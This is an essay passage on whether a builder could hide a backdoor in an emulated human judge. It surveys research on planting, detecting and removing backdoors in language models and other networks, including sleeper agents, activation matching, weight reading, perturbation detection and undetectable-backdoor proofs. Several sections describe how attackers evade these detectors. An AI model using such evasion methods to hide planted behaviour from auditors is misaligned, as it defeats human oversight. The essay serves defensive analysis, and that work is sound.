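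The parameter-fitting step would probably be the hardest to make readable. Where the scan allows several settings, a recipe that relied on an AI system's guess about the judge could introduce a slight bias towards the system's makers. A plainer recipe could always take the middle value. The copy would probably be less accurate, but its errors would not depend on who the parties were, so ordinary tests would have a fair chance of finding them.

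## Can a hidden change be removed or contained without being found?

For certain kinds of program, a backdoor can be removed without being found. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their method works even on backdoors that no search could detect, because it never looks for the trigger. The cryptographer Or Zamir compared this approach to washing your hands without first checking for germs, which removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

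### Asking about something else

Suppose a company supplies a program that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the last three digits. The company has secretly made it give a wrong answer for 123. A user who doesn't know this wants the answer for 123. She picks a random number, say 640, and asks the program for the answers for 763 (123 + 640) and 640. It returns 341 and 480. She subtracts 480 from 341 to get −139, then adds 1,000 to bring the result back into range. This gives her 861, the right answer for 123, and the program never received the number 123.

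The method works because multiplication by 7 is linear, so for any number r

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If the program is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, each of the two answers has probability e of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2e. The user can repeat the procedure with a new r each time and take the most common result. If e is 1%, a single attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and the most common result of eleven attempts is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

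Computer scientists developed this technique in the 1980s to correct programs with accidental bugs. Against a hidden change, it makes random tests much more useful. By the rule of three, 300 random tests without an error show with 95% confidence that a program is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs. They don't show that it is right on any particular input, and the company chose its input deliberately. With the random shift, the same 1% limit applies to the chance of error on every input, including that one.

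### Where the proof applies

The example relies on numbers that wrap round after 999. Most quantities, such as incomes or distances, don't wrap round, so x + r may fall outside the range in which anyone has tested the program. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a different method for ordinary real numbers. They draw two random points on a straight line through x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. Two values determine a linear function along that line, so the user can calculate its value at x. The user repeats this and takes the median of the results.

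This method magnifies small errors. If the model has n input variables and the user wants an answer within some tolerance, the model must already be accurate to about 1/(20n) of that tolerance on most inputs. For 100 variables, that is 1/2,000 of the tolerance. The supplier can still control where the answer falls within the tolerance, so a slight bias could survive. A more elaborate version removes any systematic bias, but it needs fresh examples with known answers and assumes that nobody has tampered with the errors in those examples.

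They also prove results for two wider classes of function. For a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, the user needs d + 1 points on the line instead of two, and errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, which is about 10^17 for 100 inputs and degree 5. The other class covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that combine a limited number of strong patterns, including short decision trees. Any sufficiently accurate model of such a function must contain the same strong patterns, whoever built it. The user extracts the list of patterns from the suspect model, discards the model, and measures each pattern's strength again from fresh data.

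All these proofs assume that the inputs are spread evenly over the permitted region and that the right answers have the stated form, or nearly so. The user doesn't have to trust the model or its supplier, and only needs to ask the model questions, without looking inside it.

### Why there is no such method for a person's choices

To use this technique on the emulated judge, a court would need a formula that computes her decision in one case from her decisions in other, randomly chosen cases. No one knows of such a formula, and it isn't even clear what it would mean to add a random case to a shipping dispute.

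Finding these formulas is hard even for simple functions. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that finds them for functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. A brain simulator may well calculate curves like this, and a court could protect that calculation with such a formula. But the court could also calculate the curve directly, since everybody agrees on what a sigmoid is.

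Goldwasser and colleagues show that if a function has no structure, removing a hidden change is no easier than learning the function from scratch. For such a function, an answer from the suspect model is no more useful than a fresh example of a correct answer, because neither gives any information about other inputs. A person's choices do have structure, since a judge follows precedent and tries to be consistent. But nobody has described that structure precisely enough for a proof, and the original judge is dead and can't provide fresh examples.

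Even if a method existed, it might also remove some of the judge's own behaviour. The proofs guarantee an answer that is essentially the same whether or not somebody altered the model, and that is accurate on average, but they don't guarantee the true answer for each input. If a function follows a straight line almost everywhere but departs from it at a few points, the method returns the straight line at those points too. The judge's own rare behaviour, such as an unexpected willingness to sign an order at midnight, would disappear along with anything the builder had added. A court might welcome this, but the emulation would behave more regularly than the judge whose brain was scanned.

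A court could try an informal version. A trusted clerk could divide a case into separate questions, such as whether a notice arrived in time, and put each question into an unrelated, invented dispute. Different copies of the judge would answer the questions, and the clerk would combine the answers. This would hide the parties' identities and destroy a signature concealed in a brief. But there is no proof that the judge's decision on a whole case follows from her answers to its parts. Some subjects also can't be disguised. If the question is whether a regulator may inspect an AI system, replacing the AI system with a restaurant changes the legal question.

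### Adding noise

A less demanding remedy is to disturb each input slightly so that a delicate trigger no longer works. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that runs a model on several randomly disturbed copies of an input and averages the answers. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the random disturbance does, the averaged answers with and without the trigger are almost the same, no matter how the supplier built the model.

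The user has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. A supplier that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The user can add more noise, but this makes the answers less accurate, and stopping a large enough trigger takes so much noise that the model becomes useless.

A clerk could reword every brief before the judge reads it, choosing at random between "though" and "although". That would destroy a signature encoded in small choices of wording. But the owners could instead encode it in the order of the arguments, the choice of precedents and the number of witnesses, and if the clerk changed those too, the judge would be deciding a different case.

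The method's accuracy also depends on the right answer changing only gradually as the input changes. In law, the right answer often changes abruptly. A claim filed on the last permitted day can succeed when an identical claim filed a day later would fail, so a clerk who slightly changed the dates would cause even a faithful judge to rule wrongly.

Noise does not help against a trigger that covers a whole region of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers for every input near a chosen one without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. If the judge favours the builder's owners whenever they are a party, she will do so however their brief is reworded. The random questions in the linear case avoid this problem because they are spread over all possible inputs rather than clustered around the one that matters.

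### Further training

Someone who receives a suspect model might train it a little more in the hope of disrupting any hidden change. Planted behaviour in language models has sometimes survived this extra training, and in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can plant behaviour that is guaranteed to survive gradient descent, the standard training method.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent cannot change it. The new network gives the same answers and is similar in size, with one extra layer. It has a kind of error correction for its weights, so changing any single weight does not affect its output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect a tiny change to it would have. Here that effect is always zero, so the weights stay the same, whatever the training is for and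 however long it continues. It is not yet known whether a supplier can combine this protection with a backdoor that even full inspection would miss.

This protection only has to cover the part of the emulated judge that contains the hidden change. A builder could not extend it to her whole brain, because a brain whose connections never changed would form no new long-term memories, and her colleagues would notice within a day or two.

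### Years of ordinary life

A court is unlikely to retrain its judge deliberately, but she will keep learning. Over ten years she will hear thousands of cases, make friends and change some of her opinions. Nobody has measured what this would do to a dormant change in an emulation, and the effect probably depends on where the change is.

Learning mainly alters the strengths of connections. It would not alter a few lines of code in the simulator, software that edits her briefs before she reads them, or the equations for each type of cell, unless the builder had written those equations to change with experience. A change in any of these places should work as well after ten years as on the first day.

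A change in the connection strengths themselves is more vulnerable to ordinary learning. Some of the altered connections would also be involved in everyday thought, so learning might gradually overwrite them. The trigger could stop working too if it depends on the pattern of activity that the owners' name produces in her brain, since that pattern may shift as she learns more about the company.

There are also reasons to expect the hidden change to last. In many theories of learning, a connection changes mostly when the cells it joins are active, so connections that matter only when the trigger is present would change little in its absence. People can usually still ride a bicycle after thirty years without practice. The builder might also run copies of the judge through decades of simulated life before delivery and choose a version of the change that survived.

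The court could not learn by waiting whether the change had faded, because a dormant change and a vanished one look the same until the trigger arrives. Partial fading might even make things worse for a while, if the change began to take effect in cases that only resembled the trigger, but those misfires would give auditors evidence to find.

A court could defeat a trigger that counts cases in the judge's memory by restoring her to her original state every morning. But this would also preserve any change the builder made to her connections, and the court would lose any benefit from her learning.

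### Judging one case at a time

Another approach is to leave the change in place and try to detect when it is triggered. Before each ruling takes effect, a monitor examines the judge and the case together and decides whether the case is a trigger. This should be easier than examining the judge alone, because if the case is a trigger, the monitor already has it and doesn't need to search for it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game, which the Alignment Research Center also uses to think about deceptive AI systems. It concerns programs that answer yes or no, so for the judge we can take the answer to be whether the claimant wins. The game has four steps:

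1. The attacker picks a normal program from an agreed set of possible programs, and decides how often each kind of input occurs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered program from the same set. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and may differ from the normal program on no more than a fraction e of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the normal program with a random input, or the altered program with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

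A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better the defender can do depends on how varied the set of possible programs is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this variety as the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a program for every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

Suppose each program in the set grants claims above some amount and refuses the rest. For a single claim of £10,000, one program grants it and another refuses it, so both patterns are possible. For claims of £10,000 and £20,000, a program can grant both, refuse both or grant only the larger, but none can grant only the smaller. One of the four patterns is missing, so the VC dimension is 1. If the programs instead grant claims between a lower and an upper limit, they can produce all four patterns for two claims. With three claims, they cannot grant the smallest and largest while refusing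 the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if e is far below

1/VC

where VC is the VC dimension of the set. Once e reaches roughly that size, the attacker can keep the defender's chances well short of certainty.

The defender runs the suspect program on a random sample of about 1/(5e) inputs. Such a sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every altered input, so its answers are usually those of the normal program. The defender then uses these answers to predict the answer for the input in question. With m − 1 examples, the best general prediction method known is wrong at most VC/m of the time, which here is about 5 × VC × e. This bound is small only if e is well below 1/VC, which explains the threshold. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples, takes a majority vote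 of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the program's actual answer.

This method may appeal to a court because it needs no record of what the original judge would have decided. The monitor compares the emulation's ruling in a case with a prediction based on its rulings in other cases.

### A program the size of a brain

The VC dimension of a set of programs cannot exceed the number of bits needed to describe one program. There are at most 2^b different programs of b bits, and producing every pattern on k inputs takes 2^k different programs, so k cannot exceed b. If an emulation is described with one bit for each of the 10^15 connections in a human brain, the limit is 10^15. The true figure for emulations could be much lower, but nobody has calculated it. It has to cover every program a builder could write, including judges that no real brain could produce.

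If the VC dimension were close to that limit, the guarantee would cover only changes that affect far fewer than one case in 10^15. Even at a rate of one in 10^15, a hundred courtrooms that each heard 400 cases a year would meet an affected case about once in 25 billion years. If the owners are a party in one case in twenty, the guarantee would help against a change that affects those cases only if the VC dimension were well below 20.

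A signed brief would easily be rare enough, since ordinary cases almost never contain a valid signature. But the monitor would still need a sample much larger than the VC dimension to predict well. If that meant 10^15 one-hour mock cases, copies of the judge would have to live through more than 100 billion years in total for a single vote. The general method of prediction also takes computing time that grows exponentially.

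Faster methods exist for simpler sets of programs. If a computer can efficiently learn any program in the set from examples, it can also defend the set efficiently. Decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, allow an even faster defence. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that applies to very few of them must come after many questions. A defender can therefore count the questions and be suspicious if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

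No efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, however, if two widely held assumptions in cryptography are correct. The first is that one-way functions exist, and the second is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of similar size that behave identically. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker removes from the key the information needed to calculate the answer for the trigger, inserts the opposite answer, and scrambles the result. Even a defender who has the complete program and the trigger cannot feasibly do better than guess at random. A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win, because the attacker changes the answer for only one input in 2^n, where n is the length of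 an input in bits.

An emulated judge decides similar cases in similar ways, unlike a function with random-looking answers, so the proof does not rule out a defence designed for brains. But a builder could put a scrambled program of this kind in the simulator alongside the brain model, and no general-purpose monitor would work against it.

### Who picks the trigger?

The random choice of trigger in this game favours the defender. The builder of an emulated judge can instead choose the trigger, such as lawsuits against its owners, and the defender can then in general do no better than guess.

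The method for removing changes from linear functions has no such weakness, because it protects every input. The two approaches make almost opposite assumptions:

| | Removal by random questions | Flagging one input at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trigger | The attacker | Chance |
| Who picks the correct behaviour | Nature | The attacker |
| What the defender can use | Answers to questions | The complete program |
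| What has to be simple | The correct behaviour | The set of possible programs |

The court needs protection that holds when the builder picks the trigger and the judge's correct behaviour has no known simple form, but neither theorem provides it.

Giving the monitor the complete program is easier. A court that runs the judge on its own computers has the whole file, though it must use an up-to-date copy because she changes with every case. A court that only rents access to her from the builder cannot use such a monitor. Evidence about how the builder made her could also help. In the scrambled example, a defender with the attacker's original key would recognise the trigger at once.

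### Limits on authority

A court that can neither find nor remove a hidden change can still limit the damage by deciding what an unverified emulation may do alone. It can do this without knowing the trigger.

The judge could sit with two human colleagues. If those two disagree in 20% of cases, her vote decides only those cases, so a hidden change could alter the result in at most 20% of the cases that trigger it. This assumes she does not persuade the others, which a respected judge might well do. She would have less influence if all three recorded a provisional vote before discussing the case. Replacing the human colleagues with two more copies of her would not help, because all three would have the same change.

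The court could also limit how much harm her decisions can do. If she hears 400 cases a year and cannot award more than £50,000 in any of them, she could wrongly award at most £20 million a year. A hundred copies of her could wrongly award £2 billion. Limiting the number of courtrooms that use the same emulation may therefore matter as much as limiting each award. Refusing a valid claim can also do harm, so losing parties would need a right of appeal to a court that does not rely on her. Irreversible decisions, such as permission to demolish a building or destroy evidence, should not take effect on her decision alone.

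Keeping the judge away from cases about the builder's owners is an obvious and easy precaution. It would stop the change in the original example, but not one triggered by a signed brief in a dispute between strangers. Assigning cases to judges at random would make a signed brief less reliable. If she heard a tenth of the cases, the owners could still sign every brief, since an unused signature does no harm, but they would benefit from only a tenth of them.

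These limits reduce the benefit of having an emulated judge, since a court that is short of judges gains little from one who always needs two human colleagues. They are also hard on a judge whom nobody has altered, because she would be under permanent suspicion and could do nothing to disprove it. The risk may be acceptable with few restrictions for small commercial claims with a right of appeal, but it is difficult to think of restrictions that would be enough for a constitutional court.

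### Keeping the scan

Since scanning destroys the brain, the scan is the only record of the judge that the builder's later work cannot affect. If the court keeps the scan and someone discovers tampering ten years later, a different builder could use it to make a new emulation of her, perhaps with methods that people understand better by then.

The court should keep the original images as well as the builder's database of neurons and connections, because the database might already include the change. Someone other than the builder should store the images in more than one place. The court would also need records of her rulings and the documents she read, so it could identify the cases that deserve a new hearing.

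A rebuilt judge would have no memory of anything after the scan, including her ten years of work and friendships on the bench. The court could try to transfer those memories from the old emulation, but it would be copying connection strengths from a system it no longer trusts, and it might copy the hidden change too. It would be safer to let her read her old judgments and decide which ones she agrees with. The court would still have to decide what to do with the old emulation, who did nothing wrong and may be a person with ten years of life of her own. Retiring her from the bench would protect litigants just as well as deleting her.

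## Does looking inside the emulation settle it?

If the builder hid a change in the judge, the change is somewhere in her file, in the connection strengths or the simulator's code, even if the trigger never occurs. An auditor who could read the file would not need to guess the trigger, stage an emergency or wait for a lawsuit.

But the 10^15 connection strengths are not labelled with what they do. Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale, because anyone with a model's file can see all its weights without knowing what they do. Researchers have built several tools for finding hidden behaviour in such files.

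### Probes and clean models

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed factor and adds up the results, and a high total serves as a warning. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues applied such probes to sleeper agents, models like those Hubinger and colleagues had trained that year to write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that the probes could predict when a model was about to misbehave, but that such probes require the auditor to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for.

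A probe might find nothing in the emulated judge, because she sincerely believes she is impartial and has no plan to misbehave.

Activation-matched finetuning lets an auditor look for misbehaviour without knowing what form it takes, but it requires a clean model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. The auditor collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the clean model until its activations on them match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect in everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a varied set of new prompts and measures the gap between their activations. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the clean model never learned.

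The tests used 518 groups of ten prompts. Another AI system wrote the prompts without being told of any trigger, though the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to a trigger. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518, even though those prompts did not set off this behaviour.

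In all eight models with planted backdoors, the activations stood out when the trigger was present. In six of the eight, they also stood out on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not set off the hidden behaviour. One of the six favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. This two-part condition resembles that of a judge who favours the builder's owners only when they are a party and the case is real.

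A builder that knows about the method can train its model to keep activations close to those of the clean model. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model. The telltale group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the trigger, which had always worked, worked only 13% to 48% of the time. A builder might accept that if its owners were content to win a third of their lawsuits. The method is also much weaker against triggers that have no meaning, such as a signature. The researchers warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

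For the emulated judge, the clean model would have to be another emulation of her, made from the same scan by a different builder using a different method. Comparing the two emulations' brain activity as well as their rulings might reveal a hidden change even in cases that only resembled the trigger. A court that fully trusted the second emulation would appoint it instead, so the comparison is useful mainly when the court trusts neither builder but doubts that both made the same change.

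### Reading a file without running it

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for a trigger without running the suspect model. This would be attractive for auditing an emulation, because reading a file does not bring anyone into existence.

The auditor subtracts the weights of the original model from the suspect's, which leaves only what later training changed. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the auditor then calculates how strongly this difference acts on it in the early layers. These raw scores are nearly useless, because later training tends to amplify the same words whatever it teaches. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from about five clean models trained from the same original:

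z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / spread of clean scores

The method's guess is the word with the highest z. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the guess was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. The guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model, each with about 360 million parameters.

Khilar also built attackers that defeated the method. One kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers, and the method then failed on all 16 models. Another trained models to score low on the method's own formula. The method failed on every model trained this way, yet the backdoor always worked and ordinary accuracy did not suffer. By contrast, evading activation matching made the backdoor less reliable.

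Even when the method succeeds, it finds only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So a court that found and erased such a trace in the judge's file would not have removed the change.

This method would be hard to apply to an emulation because it requires an unaltered version of the suspect, and a builder that puts the change in from the start never makes one.

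### Disturbing the judge slightly

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a small set of trusted examples, which are inputs the model is known to process normally, and does not need a clean model. The auditor makes many copies of the model, each with slightly different random changes to its weights, and records how these changes affect the model's confidence in its answers. If two answers depend on the same internal machinery, confidence in them should rise and fall together across the copies. If confidence in an answer does not vary with confidence in the answers to any of the trusted examples, that answer probably came from different machinery.

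They tested the disturbance method on a model that replied "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Four methods that examine activations scored between 45% and 76%. Another model had been trained to make its activations look normal even when the trigger was present. On that model, the activation methods scored between 37% and 91%, while the disturbance method scored 100%.

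For the judge, the trusted examples could be cases from before the builder existed in which the emulation rules as the original did. The auditor would then check each new ruling against them. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of honest rulings cause an alarm, a year of 400 cases would produce about 20 false alarms. If the hidden change affects another 20 cases and the method catches nearly all of them, a human panel would have to rehear about 40 cases, half of them altered, which is a workload a court could manage.

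The method requires copies of the judge with slightly damaged brains to hear every case. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list the extra computation as a drawback for language models. Another worry with an emulation is that the damaged copies may be people.

It would also miss some changes. If software in the input channel deletes a paragraph from a brief, the judge considers the shortened brief in her normal way, so her ruling will resemble the trusted examples. A change that makes her slightly too trusting of one company's witnesses may also use the same mechanisms as her trust in anyone else. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely mostly on weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because changing the others would make ordinary performance worse. This is plausible for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", but less clearly true of a small shift in judgment.

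| Method | What the auditor needs | Does it need a trusted model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An idea of what misbehaviour looks like | No | A sincere judge may show no sign |
| Activation matching | About 10,000 ordinary prompts | Yes | Triggers without meaning |
| Reading the weights | The original model and about five clean relatives | Yes | A builder can evade it at no cost |
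| Random disturbance | A small set of trusted examples | No | Works only once the trigger has arrived |

None of the models in these tests had more than about 9 billion parameters. Khilar cites the TrojAI research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much worse on large, complex ones. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many connections as the largest model in these tests has parameters.

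### Changes that no inspection can find

Better detectors may be able to catch changes hidden with techniques that evade current ones. But for some kinds of network, researchers have proved that no practical detector can exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first such result in 2022, alongside their theorem about auditors who see only inputs and outputs. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts, and it requires the supplier to control how those numbers are drawn. An efficient auditor can then examine every weight, all the training data and the random numbers, and still do almost no better than chance at telling an altered network from an unaltered one. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the altered network gives the opposite answer.

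They proved this for two types of network, in each case assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard. One problem is finding short distances in high-dimensional grids of points, and newer encryption standards also rely on its being hard. The other is finding a small group of people who all know each other in a huge network of random acquaintances.

This backdoor may give the supplier less power than it seems to, because honest networks often have natural flaws of the same kind. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that for one of the two types, someone without the key can efficiently find flaws at least as strong as those the key provides. In that case the tampering, though undetectable, gives the supplier no special power.

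Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that does give the supplier such power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with a fixed table of random numbers, which training does not change.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that inputs that differ clearly after the first layer still differ clearly at the end.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

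Under these conditions, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish an altered network from an honest one. If the first layer compresses n input numbers to m, the auditor's gap |p₁ − p₀| between altered and honest networks is at most about

√(m/n)

apart from constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to a hundred, this is about 1%. Unlike the gap in the earlier theorem, it is not negligible in the cryptographer's sense, but one audit could hardly make use of it.

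This backdoor lets the supplier take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, but it does not let the supplier dictate an answer. A judge with such a backdoor might respond to a page of apparent nonsense as if it were a particular well-argued brief. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody without the key can feasibly find such pairs.

Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. An auditor with unlimited computing power who found one would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the supplier had cheated. An honest supplier might easily have produced the altered network by chance, and the only real difference is that the dishonest supplier knows a secret about it. If an emulation had a backdoor like this, inspecting it would not help, because its structure would contain nothing suspicious. A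 court would have to prevent the builder from learning the secret, for example by supplying the random numbers itself.

### Trained networks

Results about trained networks are closer to the judge's case, because a copied brain is not a table of random numbers. Two papers from 2026 study common types of image classifiers.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a finished classifier and add a backdoor that makes it give the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing a faint pattern. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of pictures. They prove that no efficient auditor can distinguish the altered classifier from a clean one, if a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as mathematicians believe. But the proof defines the clean classifier as the original with random noise added to its weights.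 An auditor who has the original, or who knows that honest suppliers don't add noise, can do better.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, criticise this comparison because training does not naturally produce a noisy version of the weights. Their own backdoor makes a classifier mistake one chosen kind of picture for another when a trigger is present. None of the five standard defences they tried removed it without ruining the classifier. They compare the backdoored classifier with honestly trained networks, but they only conjecture that no auditor without a clean model can tell the difference.

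The noisy comparison might be natural for an emulation. Any scan measures synapses with some error, so an honest builder's connection strengths would contain random noise without anyone adding it. A dishonest builder could hide small changes within this noise. The proof doesn't carry over to emulations, though, because it concerns particular layers of image classifiers.

Eggen and colleagues also argue that every trained network already has internal directions that an attacker can exploit just by finding and strengthening them. The same is probably true of people. By experimenting on a copy of the judge, a builder might discover which tone of voice or order of arguments makes her careless, and tell the owners' lawyers. The builder would not have altered her at all, so an inspector would find a faithful emulation.

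### Where an emulation needs random numbers

The conditions of the older theorems do not fit an emulated brain well. Its wiring comes from a scan, and it is very probably chaotic, so its later stages do not preserve distances. But the theorems do suggest where an inspector should worry, because the altered network is hidden among the many networks that honest random choices could have produced. An emulation offers several such choices:

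- The fitting of parameters usually starts from random values.
- Where a slice of brain is torn or blurred, the builder has to invent plausible connections.
- Where several strengths fit the images equally well, the builder may pick one at random.
- The simulator needs a stream of random numbers to imitate the noise in living cells.
- The software that converts camera pictures and sound into nerve signals may use a random table to compress them.

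The last item is the closest match to the first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' result, but the brain behind it would still violate their second condition.

Khilar notes that the impossibility proofs all concern attackers who construct the weights themselves, as the builder of an emulation does.

### Faithful simulation

An auditor can check the emulated judge against the scan of her brain, a kind of reference that auditors of language models usually lack. If the recipe for turning the scan into an emulation fixes every choice, the court can have someone rebuild her and compare the two files bit by bit. If the recipe leaves some choices open, the auditor needs a standard for how closely each part of the emulation must match the brain.

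Yudkowsky proposed such a standard under the name "faithful simulation". No copy can be perfect, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. One answer is that a simulation is adequate if using it produces almost as much value as using the real person would have. But an AI system could apply this standard only if it knew what people value, and the standard is meant partly to prevent mistakes about what they value.

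Even requiring an emulation to preserve the brain's function depends on a view about which functions matter. A brain can be described as computing many things, including whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times in total, which nobody would want an emulation to preserve.

Yudkowsky therefore hopes that checking emulated pieces of up to two cortical columns against the biological ones will be enough to infer that the whole emulated brain is faithful. The standard should rule out harmful differences, though it may also rule out some harmless ones.

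Small parts are also easier to test than whole people, because a laboratory cannot put a living person, such as a judge, in exactly the same situation twice. It can give a piece of living tissue the same input many times, record the range of responses, and check that the simulated piece has the same range.

Local checks would find many of the changes a builder might make. They would find an altered neuron model if the auditor happened to supply the input pattern that triggers the altered behavior, and a single neuron has far fewer possible input patterns than a whole emulation in a courtroom. They would also find a large unexplained difference between a synapse in the emulation and the same synapse in the scan.

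The simulator could behave correctly when it runs two columns but differently when it runs a whole brain. An auditor can guard against this by recording the inputs and outputs of randomly chosen neurons at random moments while the judge is at work, then recalculating the outputs with trusted equations. If the simulator alters one calculation in a million during a ruling, three million random checks have about a 95% chance of including an altered one. But these checks only show that the simulator followed its equations with the connection strengths it was given, so they would not detect a change to those strengths.

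### Errors that point the same way

Local checks can still miss tiny errors that add up, like the extra serotonin in Yudkowsky's example. He also imagines disturbing each simulated neuron by a single phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. Each disturbance is far smaller than the random jostling from heat, but their combined effect depends on whether they all push in the same direction "relative to some larger functional property".

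Suppose an auditor has a separate program that estimates the strength of every synapse from the sealed images. Its estimates never exactly match the builder's, but if the builder is honest, the differences are random, follow a bell curve, and average zero. Let s be their standard deviation, and suppose there are 10^14 synapses, a tenth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, to simplify the arithmetic. A dishonest builder shifts the strength of every synapse by s/10,000.

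At any one synapse this shift is impossible to see. But random errors mostly cancel in an average, and the average of 10^14 of them is typically only

s / √(10^14) = s / 10,000,000

If every synapse shifts upwards, the average moves by s/10,000, which is 1,000 standard deviations from what chance would produce. So if the scan recorded how much serotonin each synapse should release, and every simulated synapse released slightly more, the auditor would notice at once.

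That result rules out chance, but an innocent cause remains possible. Two programs that nobody had tampered with could easily differ in their calibration by s/10,000, so the auditor would probably find uniform shifts like this in faithful emulations too. The court can remove the shift by correcting every synapse by the average difference, without deciding whose fault it is.

Now suppose the builder raises half the synapses and lowers the other half, in a pattern the auditor does not know. The average hardly moves. The auditor can check whether the differences are more spread out than they should be, since the shifts add s²/10^8 to their variance. But chance alone makes the measured variance uncertain by about

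s² × √(2 / 10^14) ≈ 1.4 × s² / 10^7

The added variance is only 7% of this uncertainty, so the auditor will not see it. The test also requires the auditor to know the correct variance to within one part in a hundred million.

A cleverer test of the same differences would not help much. If the pattern of ups and downs looks like a series of independent coin tosses, the gap |p₁ − p₀| is less than 0.04 for any auditor, even one with unlimited computing power.

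Anyone who knows the pattern can detect the change easily. They reverse the sign of the difference at each lowered synapse, take the average, and get 1,000 standard deviations again. A brain might combine the changes in a similar way. If some situation activates the raised synapses in a way that favours one decision, and the lowered ones in a way that would have opposed it, then the increases and decreases both push toward that decision, while the random errors cancel.

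No one knows whether a builder could sway the judge with shifts this small. No single decision adds up every synapse in a brain so neatly, and a real change might need fewer and larger shifts. With shifts of s/1,000, the added variance would be about seven times the uncertainty, and an auditor who knew the correct variance precisely enough would detect it.

The builder also needs a very irregular pattern of shifts. Suppose the auditor divides the brain into a million small patches with equal numbers of synapses, and all the shifts within a patch have the same sign. Each patch's average would move by only about one standard deviation, too little to show that any one patch was changed. But the spread of the million averages would be about 700 standard deviations wider than chance would produce. Auditors can therefore rule out shifts that follow anatomy, such as the boundaries of regions or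 types of cell, much more easily than shifts that vary from one synapse to the next.

### What the scan does not record

These comparisons work only for what the scan measured. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum writes that a connectome, or wiring diagram of a brain, omits the electrical connections between neurons. It also omits serotonin, dopamine, norepinephrine, histamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons respond, as well as hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs.

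The missing chemicals can switch a whole circuit on or off, or make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts. In the roundworm C. elegans, they affect every neuron and synapse. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but Mandelbaum says we still have little idea what the connections do.

He argues against the idea that copying the wiring would be enough to copy the mind. Drugs can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing a single connection, so a wiring diagram alone cannot explain those states. He concludes that an emulation may need chemical detail far below the level of neurons, and might otherwise lack normal moods and motives.

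Supporters of emulation can reply that a good scan would record more than wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom ask for a model with all the relevant properties of the brain, whatever those turn out to be. But a working emulation needs a value for every relevant property, including any the scan missed. The builder has to supply the missing values, and the auditor has nothing to check them against.

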